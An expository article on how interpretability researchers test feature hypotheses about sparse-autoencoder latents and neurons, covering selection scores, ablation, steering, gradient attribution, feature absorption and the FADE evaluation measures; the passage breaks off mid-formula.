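# Testing feature hypotheses in mechanistic interpretability against several criteria at once

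## What a feature hypothesis claims and why one test cannot settle it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of their work consists of labelling internal parts, for example calling one unit a curve detector or saying that another tracks whether a review is favourable. Each label is a feature hypothesis, a claim that a unit or direction inside the network represents a stated property, has a stated effect on the network's output, or both. These hypotheses are easy to propose but hard to confirm, because a unit can pass almost any single test while doing something other than what its label implies. Researchers have therefore begun to require that a feature pass several tests together.

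### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. This list is a vector h, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In some layers each entry is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious approach is to interpret each neuron separately.

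Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for something the three have in common and found nothing; the neuron responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

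One proposed cause of neurons with mixed meanings is superposition. A network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own weighted combination of neurons, which works tolerably well when few of the properties are present at once. But Bricken and colleagues show that a neuron can end up with mixed meanings without superposition. In their example, four equally common kinds of input never occur together, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model gets that kind right but has to guess among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the mixed neuron.

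Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions, that is, to weighted combinations of neurons. A *feature*, in the sense that matters here, is a direction or unit in a network's activations that someone proposes as the representation of some property. The usual tool for finding candidates is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

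$$h = b + Dz + e$$

Here b is a constant vector, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z is a long list of coefficients, most of them zero for any given token. The error e is whatever the sum doesn't capture. It complicates experiments on z, because dropping e changes the model's output even when the coefficients stay the same. Each coordinate of z is a *latent*. A latent has a fixed decoder direction and an activation value that varies with the input, and it fires when that value is above zero.

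An encoder f computes z from h. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the quantity that training makes small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - Df(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second is a penalty on active latents, often the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

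That formula contains no terms for sentiment, curves or Arabic, so a person or another language model supplies the name afterwards. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that each latent matches one nameable thing. The dictionary may split a property across several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb a broader property on the inputs it covers, so that the latent that seems to represent the broader property is inactive on those inputs.

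### Four claims under one name

Suppose somebody announces that a certain latent is "the positive-sentiment feature". At least four claims may be hiding in that phrase.

- **Sensitivity:** when a text is favourable, the latent usually fires.
- **Specificity:** when the latent fires, the text is usually favourable.
- **Use:** the model's own output depends on the latent in the way the name implies.
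- **Generality:** all of this holds for every kind of favourable text, including dry letters of reference and praise by way of negation ("not bad at all").

A latent can satisfy one of these and fail the rest. A latent that fires on every token is perfectly sensitive but uninformative. One that fires only on the word "superb" may be very specific, but it misses nearly all praise. A latent might also track favourable tone without a mistake while no later layer uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make much the same distinction between features that predict sentiment, features that help to steer it, and features through which the model reaches its own sentiment decision. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the disagreement over what neurons detect to the variety of claims people may be making.

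### Four tests that a wrong hypothesis can pass

The sentiment example has a real precedent. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network of 4,096 units trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers then fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the units, noticed that it relied on surprisingly few of them, and singled out one as the sentiment neuron.

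The easiest check is to run a large body of text through the model, list the passages that activate the unit most (its top-activating examples), and see what they share. If the list consists of glowing film reviews, a latent for film reviews, or for emphatic language of any kind, could have produced it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents this problem in BERT, an early language model. On a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron in the same unmodified model seemed to represent something unrelated, and a corpus of books suggested a third reading. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

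A high percentage is of limited use if it describes only a neuron's strongest activations. *TinyEmo* (2024), a paper on emotional reasoning about images, presents a "love" neuron for which 98% of the top 50 activations come from that class, and a "sadness" neuron for which 100% do. These figures do not cover either neuron's weaker activations, where most of its behaviour may lie, and they do not show how many sad images the "sadness" neuron missed.

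**Correlation.** A better check scores many texts for sentiment and correlates the scores with the latent's activation over its whole range. But the latent may track something else that accompanies sentiment in the data. If happy customers use more exclamation marks, a latent for exclamation marks will correlate with praise. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner case, a neuron that leads a translation model to choose the Spanish masculine article. In the paper's imaginary training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron then fits "doctor" and "male" equally well, and more data of the same sort can't show which reading is right. Only the "doctor" reading would make the model biased.

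Two kinds of input can help separate competing hypotheses about what a latent responds to. A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical twin. For sentiment, the pair might be "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting", which share their topic, length and punctuation. A *hard negative* is an input that resembles the described property but lacks it. "Nobody could call this film a brilliant triumph" uses the vocabulary of praise but isn't praise, so a latent that only tracks such vocabulary will fire on it, showing that it doesn't track praise itself. Both kinds of input help establish what a latent responds to, but not whether the model uses that latent.

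**Ablation** means setting a feature's activation to zero, or to some reference value, and measuring how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early general statement of the idea. If the model gets worse at judging sentiment when we ablate our latent, the latent might still be one for opinionated writing in general, or one that the model needs for following any instruction. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a single positive-to-negative direction degraded the readout of sentiment in three language models, by 37.2 percentage points in the worst case, while removing random directions of matched size did not. This control makes it implausible that removing any direction would have had the same effect, but the direction could still have several functions, and the paper does not claim to have found the unique cause.

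Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the well-known sentiment neuron from a sentiment classifier and found that performance barely changed and sometimes improved. A classifier built on 100 random neurons could do better than one built on the sentiment neuron. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the network represents sentiment only in this neuron, but it is compatible with the weaker hypothesis that this neuron is one of many that carry sentiment. *TinyEmo* also reports that other neurons compensate when one is turned off.

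*Steering* with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations and measuring how the output changes. OpenAI did something close to this by overwriting the sentiment neuron's value, which pushed generated reviews towards praise or complaint. But a unit can have the effect a hypothesis predicts without responding to the inputs the hypothesis names. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies neurons in the language model GPT-2 small whose outputs point along the model's sentiment direction. One of them seems to fire on "however" and "on the other hand" when these follow something negative. Turning it up should shift the sentiment of the text, but it would be odd to call it a detector of favourable text.

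An intervention can also work through a route the model never normally takes. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose internal state has three coordinates and whose output is the sum of the last two. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third coordinate. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B changes B's state to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. The third coordinate stays at 0. The copied component depends on A's first coordinate, which the output ignores, and changes B's output through the second, which is zero on both original inputs. If A were a favourable review and B a neutral one, this result could wrongly suggest that the direction carries sentiment in the model.

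### Curve detectors and the Arabic-script feature

The practice of gathering different kinds of evidence for one feature is older than sparse autoencoders. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and reported ones that tracked quotations, brackets or line length. Many people doubted such findings. Olah and colleagues hoped to persuade sceptics with a single case, the curve detectors of InceptionV1. These are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation.

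The researchers offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite one of the neurons show a curve. Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves excite it too, whereas straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. When a photograph is rotated, the neuron gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. The other three arguments concern the neuron's connections. The weights leading into it implement a recognisable curve-detecting algorithm. Later units that use its output detect circles, spirals and similar shapes. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following that algorithm, behave much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later published this reconstruction in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

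*Curve Detectors* sorts this evidence under four claims. Causality means that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that accompanies curves. Generality means that they respond to curves of many radii, colours and textures, purity means that they have no second meaning, and "family" means that together they cover every orientation. The article also warns that top examples can mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, so a reader might mistake it for a clock detector. The researchers established that the curves were responsible only by tracing which parts of each image drove the activation.

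One author also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, weighted by how strongly it fired, and the article attributes the rest mostly to labelling errors and misfires. The evidence is weakest for sensitivity on natural photographs. The authors chose not to publish a precision-recall curve, because labelling mistakes among the huge number of images that left the neuron silent would have swamped the recall figure. Neurons also may not be quite the right unit. Gorton (2024) returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some neurons that had resisted interpretation also help to represent interpretable features.

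Bricken and colleagues applied this style of argument to language models. For each of a few latents, they tried to establish five claims: the latent is specific, it is sensitive, it has an appropriate downstream effect, no single neuron has the same function, and a similar latent appears in another model (universality). Their fullest example is a latent for Arabic script.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent barely fires and 98% where its activation is above 5. The evidence for sensitivity is more mixed. For example, the latent doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic-script latent does. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with a score for Arabic script.

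The researchers tested the latent's effect on output in two ways. They set it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, to see whether the samples changed in line with the label. These tests were an independent check on the label because the autoencoder learns only from activations, not from the model's output. The neuron most similar to the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, the researchers found a latent whose activations correlate with the original's at 0.91.

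This evidence goes well beyond a list of top examples. Still, the paper acknowledges that its features were chosen because they are easy to analyse, and a script with its own block of character codes is among the easiest. The paper calls 0.74 a substantial correlation without saying what value would have refuted the hypothesis.

### Conjunctive tests

The reasoning in both cases is that of converging evidence. *Curve Detectors* puts it plainly: if every perspective gives the same story, the researchers are unlikely to be missing something big. A reader weighs the evidence as a whole, and strong results in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. A *conjunctive test* is stricter. It consists of several criteria, each with a measure and a threshold, and it confirms the hypothesis only if the feature meets every one:

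$$\text{confirm} \iff m_k \ge t_k \ \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K$$

where m is the measured value on a criterion and t its threshold, with the signs arranged so that higher is better. For the sentiment latent, one criterion might concern minimal pairs, another hard negatives, another the effect of ablation on sentiment judgements, and another the absence of such an effect on unrelated tasks. Excellent scores on the rest cannot buy back a failure on one.

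Testing against several criteria helps because a wrong hypothesis that passes one will often fail another. The hypothesis about the exclamation-mark latent fails on minimal pairs, and the one about the "however" neuron fails any test of when the neuron fires. Lee and colleagues object that intervening on many proposed features changes several behaviours at once, gives different results on similar inputs, and leaves rival features equally good as explanations. They want claims that an experiment could in principle refute, and a hypothesis with a threshold set beforehand is such a claim.

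Passing every test still does not prove a hypothesis, because tests rule out only the rivals they can distinguish from it. In the three-number example, the misleading direction separates A from B, so it passes a correlation test. It also passes the copying test and ablation, since subtracting A's component along it changes the state to (1, −1, 1), which gives an output of 0. The direction passes all three tests even though the model does not use the feature. Exposing the error requires testing the ignored coordinate and the idle coordinate separately, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

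A failed test is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie with the hypothesis, the method that found the feature, or the test itself. A real feature can fail an ablation test because other units carry the same information, or fail a sensitivity test because the autoencoder has split the property across several latents.

Researchers first choose candidate features, usually by a score computed over thousands of latents. They then test when each candidate fires, on inputs not used for selection, and what it does, by ablation and steering. They also need to test the whole procedure on control cases, some where it should find a feature and some where it should find none, and to work out how often a true feature would pass every criterion and how often a false one would. A study of features for ungrammatical sentences applies these steps to a single property. The next questions are whether a feature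 that passes on one phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, also passes on others, and whether the verdict should be graded or a plain pass or fail.

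## How candidate features are chosen

One public sparse autoencoder for a single layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 latents. Researchers can't run every test on all of them, so they have to choose candidates using a score that takes little compute. That score usually measures when a latent fires, but much of the later testing concerns how the latent affects the model's output, and a high score is a poor guide to that.

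### Contrastive selection

The common method starts with two sets of text, one with the property being studied and one without it. For sentiment, these could be favourable and unfavourable reviews. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe this method for text with and without reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, and it works the same way for other properties.

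They run each text through the model and the autoencoder, which gives every latent one activation per token. Texts differ in length, so the next step is to pool these activations into one number per text. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over token positions t:

$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x, t)$$

If latent i has activations 0, 1, 0 and 4 on "The soup was delicious", its pooled value is the maximum, 4. The average would be 1.25, and averaging over a long review would make a latent that fires strongly on a single word hard to detect. The maximum tends to be higher in longer texts because the latent has more chances to fire, so the two sets should contain texts of similar length.

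Each latent now has one list of pooled values for the texts with the property (+) and another for the texts without it (−). The simplest score is the difference between the two means:

$$m_i = \bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$$

This favours latents that happen to have large activations. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+ - 1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_- - 1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

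A third score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random text with the property has a higher pooled value than a random text without it. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, and it depends only on the order of the values. Ma and colleagues also try a frequency ratio, which compares how often the latent exceeds a small threshold in each set. They add 0.01 to both frequencies to avoid dividing by zero. The last step is to rank all latents by the chosen score and keep the top k, which is 100 for Ma and colleagues.

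In a hypothetical example with four reviews in each set, latent A has pooled values of 4, 5, 6 and 5 on the favourable reviews and 2, 3, 1 and 2 on the unfavourable ones. Latent B has 0, 0, 0 and 20 on the favourable reviews and 0 on every unfavourable one. For A, the means are 5 and 2 and both variances are 2/3, so d = 3/0.82, or about 3.7. For B, the means are 5 and 0, the variances are 100 and 0, and the pooled standard deviation is √50, so d is about 0.71.

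| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3 | 5 |
| Cohen's d | 3.7 | 0.71 |
| ROC-AUC (ties count half) | 1 | 0.63 |
| Frequency ratio | 1 | 26 |

A ranks first on two of the scores and B ranks first on two. B is specific but misses three out of four favourable reviews, while A fires on everything, but more strongly on praise. How ties are counted also matters, because most latents don't fire on most texts. B wins 4 of the 16 comparisons used to calculate its ROC-AUC and ties the other 12. The formula that Ma and colleagues give counts only outright wins, so it would score B at 0.25, worse than chance, even though B never fires on an unfavourable review.

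On real data, the choice of score seems to matter less. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, Ma and colleagues found that the top 100 latents by Cohen's d, by ROC-AUC and by frequency ratio overlapped substantially. However, the latents in each list also had to meet the same minimum d and ROC-AUC, which would make the lists more alike.

Like any correlation, these scores can reflect something that merely accompanies the property. For example, many of the candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues found responded to a few words typical of reasoning text. The study of ungrammatical sentences scores its latents on minimal pairs instead.

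The token at which the researcher scores a latent also matters. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares latents selected at the target word with latents selected at the token just before it, where the model is still predicting that word. Selecting at the earlier token made detection worse on all ten models and improved intervention on only some.

### Why a high score does not predict an effect

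*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents, selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability to 0.353. Doing the same to the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit to the activations was only a quarter as large.

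Guo and colleagues caution that they picked this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule required a case where selection by gradients had beaten selection by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. So the example shows that a ranking can mislead, but not how often it does.

To predict the effect of an edit, they use a quantity they call *intervention attribution*. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit, so that the intervention changes H to H + Δ(H). When steering, the edit is the same multiple of the latent's direction on every prompt. When ablating, it is minus whatever the latent contributes on that prompt. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of H. The attribution is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts:

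$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

One backward pass per prompt gives a gradient that can be used for every latent in the dictionary. This calculation is an older method called attribution patching. Guo and colleagues use it as the standard for judging activation-based scores.

Their first result is that such scores do not in general determine α. Take two prompts with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The function F(x) could be x₁, x₁ + 5x₂ or x₁ − 5x₂, since all three fit both prompts. Every correlation, mean difference or probe computed from these prompts is the same for all three functions, but steering by one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by 0, 5 and −5 respectively. The general proof similarly adds to F a linear function that is constant across the observed activations. This preserves the differences between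 observed outputs, and subtracting the constant preserves the outputs themselves. But if the average edit has any part outside the span of the differences between observed activations, the added function can be chosen to give α any value.

A researcher who has the model can compute its gradient directly, and Guo and colleagues recommend doing so. Their result limits what the scores alone can establish, and it partly reflects small samples. They compare prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, and no such group in their evaluation has more than eleven prompts. The observed differences therefore span at most ten dimensions, while the activations at one position have between 768 and 4,096 entries. In the median case, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside that span, though more prompts would cover more directions.

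But a gap can remain even when prompts cover every direction. Suppose we fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the component of the final token's activation along a latent's direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average change that an edit makes to this component gives the *probe-implied change*, ρ. Write ū for the average edit, γ for the average gradient, and v for the change across all the activations that usually accompanies a change of that size in the component. Then

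$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top\gamma)}_{s} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top\gamma}_{c} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(H)-\bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H)-\gamma)\right]}_{e}$$

The first term, s, is the *Stein residual*, the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the average local slope. If H is −1 or 1 with equal probability and F(x) = x³, the fitted line has slope 1, but the local slope is 3 at both points.

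The *omitted-variable term*, c, arises because activations that vary together in ordinary text may not vary together under an edit. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has slope 1, but editing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

The *edit-gradient covariance*, e, is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together, as they may in ablation. Suppose H is 0 or 2 with equal probability and F(x) = x²/4. Setting H to zero is then an edit of 0 or −2, and the corresponding local slopes are 0 and 1. The average edit times the average slope is −½, which is also the probe-implied change. The attribution is the average of each edit times its slope, which is −1.

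This last example also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting H to zero has an effect of 0 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, for an average of −½. The probe's estimate is exactly right, but the attribution is twice the correct size because a gradient only describes small changes. Whether gradients predict the effects of full-sized interventions in language models is therefore an empirical question.

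### How well gradients predict interventions

Guo and colleagues measured it on four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with one sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, after removing ten prompts that occurred in both sets.

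With very small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. This nearly follows from the definition of a derivative, since the steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%. The probes' failure is more informative, because for latents chosen for their large probe slopes, those slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect. The attribution became less reliable at larger steps. When the added amount equalled the latent's maximum observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for at least 93% of the latents. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most of the latents FDFI selected.

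Ablation is a harder test because it removes everything the latent contributes. Among single-latent ablations that had a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe-implied change had the right sign in 17% to 35%. Guo and colleagues attribute the probe's low figures, which are below the 50% expected from guessing, to the probe predicting zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final token, because a prediction of zero counts as wrong.

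Probes that average over all positions largely avoid the problem, but they still overstated the attribution and differed from it in sign in 16% to 54% of cases. The choice of position therefore explains much, but not all, of the probes' poor performance.

A further experiment compared rules for choosing candidates. The researchers used each rule to pick sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on prompts not used to select it. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by mean difference in 24 of the 28, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for five comparisons. The researchers found no clear difference between attribution and FDFI. They designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

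A plain difference of means may therefore be a better starting point than the theory suggests. Attribution would also rank a latent highly if removing it damages every kind of output. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent in the Turkey example made the correct answer more likely, so that evidence doesn't support calling it the feature for the Turkish language. Activation scores suit claims about what a latent responds to, while attributions suit claims about what it does. If the hypothesis includes both claims, a researcher could look for latents that rank well on both measures, but would still have to test them on other prompts.

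### Reusing the selection data

Candidate features need to be tested on prompts other than those used to select them because a dictionary contains so many latents. If a researcher scores 16,384 latents unrelated to sentiment on 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews, each latent's Cohen's d will vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. If the latents behave roughly like independent normal variables, the highest d will be about 0.8 and the hundredth highest about 0.5, conventionally a large and a medium effect. The researcher would then have a list of 100 apparent sentiment features whose average d on new reviews would be about zero.

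The score used to select a candidate cannot also count as evidence that the candidate passed a test. Stricter thresholds that control false discoveries can shorten the list, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of how strong the remaining candidates are. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a correlation on training data as weak evidence for a predictive claim and performance on held-out data as better evidence. They recommend fixed training, validation and test sets for comparing selection rules. The validation set matters because researchers may try several layers, pooling rules, thresholds and steering strengths as well as choosing the latent, and each choice can fit the noise in the data used to make it.

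Testing on held-out data does not remove a confound that is also present in the data used to choose the feature, so the exclamation-mark latent would also pass on new reviews from the same corpus. Guo and colleagues split their prompts at random, so prompts built from the same template can appear in both sets. Holding out whole templates, sources or topics would be a harder test.

Choosing k, the number of candidates, involves a compromise. A researcher who relied on FDFI with k = 10 would never have tested the latent in 23rd place that had the larger effect on "Turkish", but raising k to 1,000 creates many more chances for a false candidate to pass every criterion by luck. The researcher should fix k beforehand. Someone who works down the ranking until a latent passes has also tested all the latents above it, and should report those too.

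### Feature splitting and absorption

All of this assumes there is a single latent to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a word, a property simple enough to check that assumption. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and its public autoencoders. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, then looked for the latent closest to the probe's direction.

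One dictionary had two latents for words that start with "L", one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. This is called *feature splitting*, and it can make a search miss a feature if the researcher doesn't notice it. If half the test words that start with "L" are capitalized and a latent fires only on those, its ROC-AUC is at most 0.75, with ties counted as half. A threshold of 0.8 would reject both latents, although together they cover the letter perfectly.

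*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases found). But it did not fire on "short", a word the model can spell. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. This second latent's decoder direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the first latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so its contribution to "starts with S" was similar.

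Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents active on "short" and found that the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. When they removed the component along the probe's direction from that latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The information about the first letter was therefore in a latent that people would normally label with the word "short".

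The sparsity penalty causes this. To represent "short" with separate latents for the word and its first letter, the autoencoder must activate both. Suppose their directions have length 1, are at right angles, and each need an activation of 1. An absolute-value penalty is then 2 units. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.4 and so lowers the loss.

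Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing when both were present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

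The result of a conjunctive test can therefore depend on which words are in the test set. The "S" latent would probably pass contrastive selection, and it would fail a strict sensitivity criterion only if the test included "short" or another exception. It would also fail an ablation test on "short", because its activation there is already zero. These failures would be due to the dictionary, since the hypothesis that the model represents first letters would be correct and the tests would measure the latent accurately.

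Researchers can respond by testing groups of latents. In *k-sparse probing*, they train a probe with a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero, choose the k latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. If F1 rises sharply when k goes up by one, the property is probably split. For "L", F1 jumped when k went from one to two. But *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* reports only modest changes in detection and intervention from using more than one latent. Absorption might also spread a property over so many word-specific latents that no small group could recover it. Choosing the group is another selection step, so it needs its own held-out data.

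### When the search finds nothing

A model may represent a property even if no latent scores well for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other explanations for low scores: the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer, the dictionary's structure may not suit the property, its training data may contain too few examples, or the encoder may be poor at finding the right coefficients. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which changing only the number of latents that one type of autoencoder could use per input, from 20 to 50, reduced the share of features it recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%.

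A probe on the original activations helps tell these explanations apart. In the first-letter study, no latent classified words as well as the linear probes did, so the information was available but the dictionary had not isolated it. If a well-trained linear probe also fails, it becomes more plausible that the property is absent, though it might still be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

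A failed search shows that no single latent in the dictionary met the threshold with the score and texts used. That is enough reason to drop a plan to monitor the property with one of those latents. How far the result supports a broader conclusion depends on whether the procedure can find features that are known to exist. If it misses the latent for Arabic script in a dictionary that has one, its failure to find a latent for sentiment is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

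## Testing when a feature fires

Researchers can treat a latent's description as a prediction about its activations. A latent described as representing praise should fire on texts that contain praise and not on texts that don't, so a researcher can collect both kinds and check. The result depends heavily on which texts they collect, because most kinds of test text are good at exposing only one of two errors. A description may be too broad, covering texts on which the latent doesn't fire, or too narrow, leaving out texts on which it does.

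### Generated text and natural text

One test is to give the description to a language model, ask it to write texts that fit, and see whether the latent fires on them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *SAEExplainer* on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Across three models and two layers of each, the site's default descriptions scored only 16% to 38%. Neuronpedia's description of one latent in Gemma-2-9B, as responding to "coding syntax" and web development, was plausible but much too broad. A text about an HTML template, written from that description, gave an activation of 0, while a text about the core library of the Dart programming language gave 135.5, well above the latent's recorded maximum of 80.6.

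Generated text is less useful for detecting descriptions that are too narrow. If a latent fires on all praise but its description mentions only praise for films, every text written from the description will still activate it. He and colleagues also score each candidate description by the highest activation among its generated texts, so a description of one very effective trigger can score higher than a description of everything the latent responds to.

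To catch descriptions that are too narrow, a researcher needs natural texts on which the latent is known to fire and a rater to judge whether the description fits them. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, say that common measures based on generated text penalise descriptions that are too broad, while those based on matching known activating text penalise ones that are too narrow. They also suggest writing descriptions in a small formal language, with separate notations for an exact word, any form of a word, and any word from a category. This makes it clearer which texts a description covers, and in their tests these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones.

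### The four measures in FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of text with a steering test. A second language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes and rates the texts. The method assumes that a text either has the property or lacks it, that the property is rare in ordinary text, that a feature for the property fires much more strongly on text that has it, and that changing the feature changes the output predictably.

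*Clarity* measures whether the description is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. GPT-4o mini writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare the activations on these texts, a_c, with the activations on ordinary sentences from a large corpus, a_n. The measure is the absolute Gini coefficient, a rescaled ROC-AUC:

$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

P is the share of all pairs in which the generated text, which has the property, activates the latent more than the ordinary text does. Clarity is 1 if this happens in every pair and 0 if it happens in half of them. If the latent almost never fires on ordinary text and a tie counts as half a pair, clarity is roughly the share of generated texts on which the latent fires.

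*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural sentences. The researchers take 500 sentences from the corpus, 50 from those that activate the feature most and 450 from across the lower ranges of activation. GPT-4o mini rates each sentence 0 if the property is absent, 1 if it is partly present, and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the 1s and compare the 2s with the 0s.

*Purity* uses the same ratings to ask whether strong activations belong only to the property. The researchers rank the sentences from highest activation to lowest and calculate the average precision:

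$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each rank j, p is the share of the first j sentences that have the property, and r is the share of all sentences with the property that appear in the first j.

Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose 10 of 500 rated sentences contain praise, and a latent fires most strongly on 10 sentences about football, then on the 10 with praise, and hardly at all on the other 480. Each sentence with praise ranks above 480 of the 490 without it, so responsiveness is 2 × 480/490 − 1, or 0.96. Precision is only 1/11 at the first sentence with praise, which ranks 11th, and rises to 10/20 at the last. Purity is the average precision over the 10 sentences with praise, which is 0.33. This low score shows that the latent also fires on something other than praise, which barely lowers responsiveness.

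*Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the property. The researchers multiply a neuron's activation, or a latent's maximum activation, by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For each factor, the model continues 50 natural texts, and GPT-4o mini judges what share of the continuations contain the property. With R₀ as the share when the factor is 0 and R_max as the largest share for any factor,

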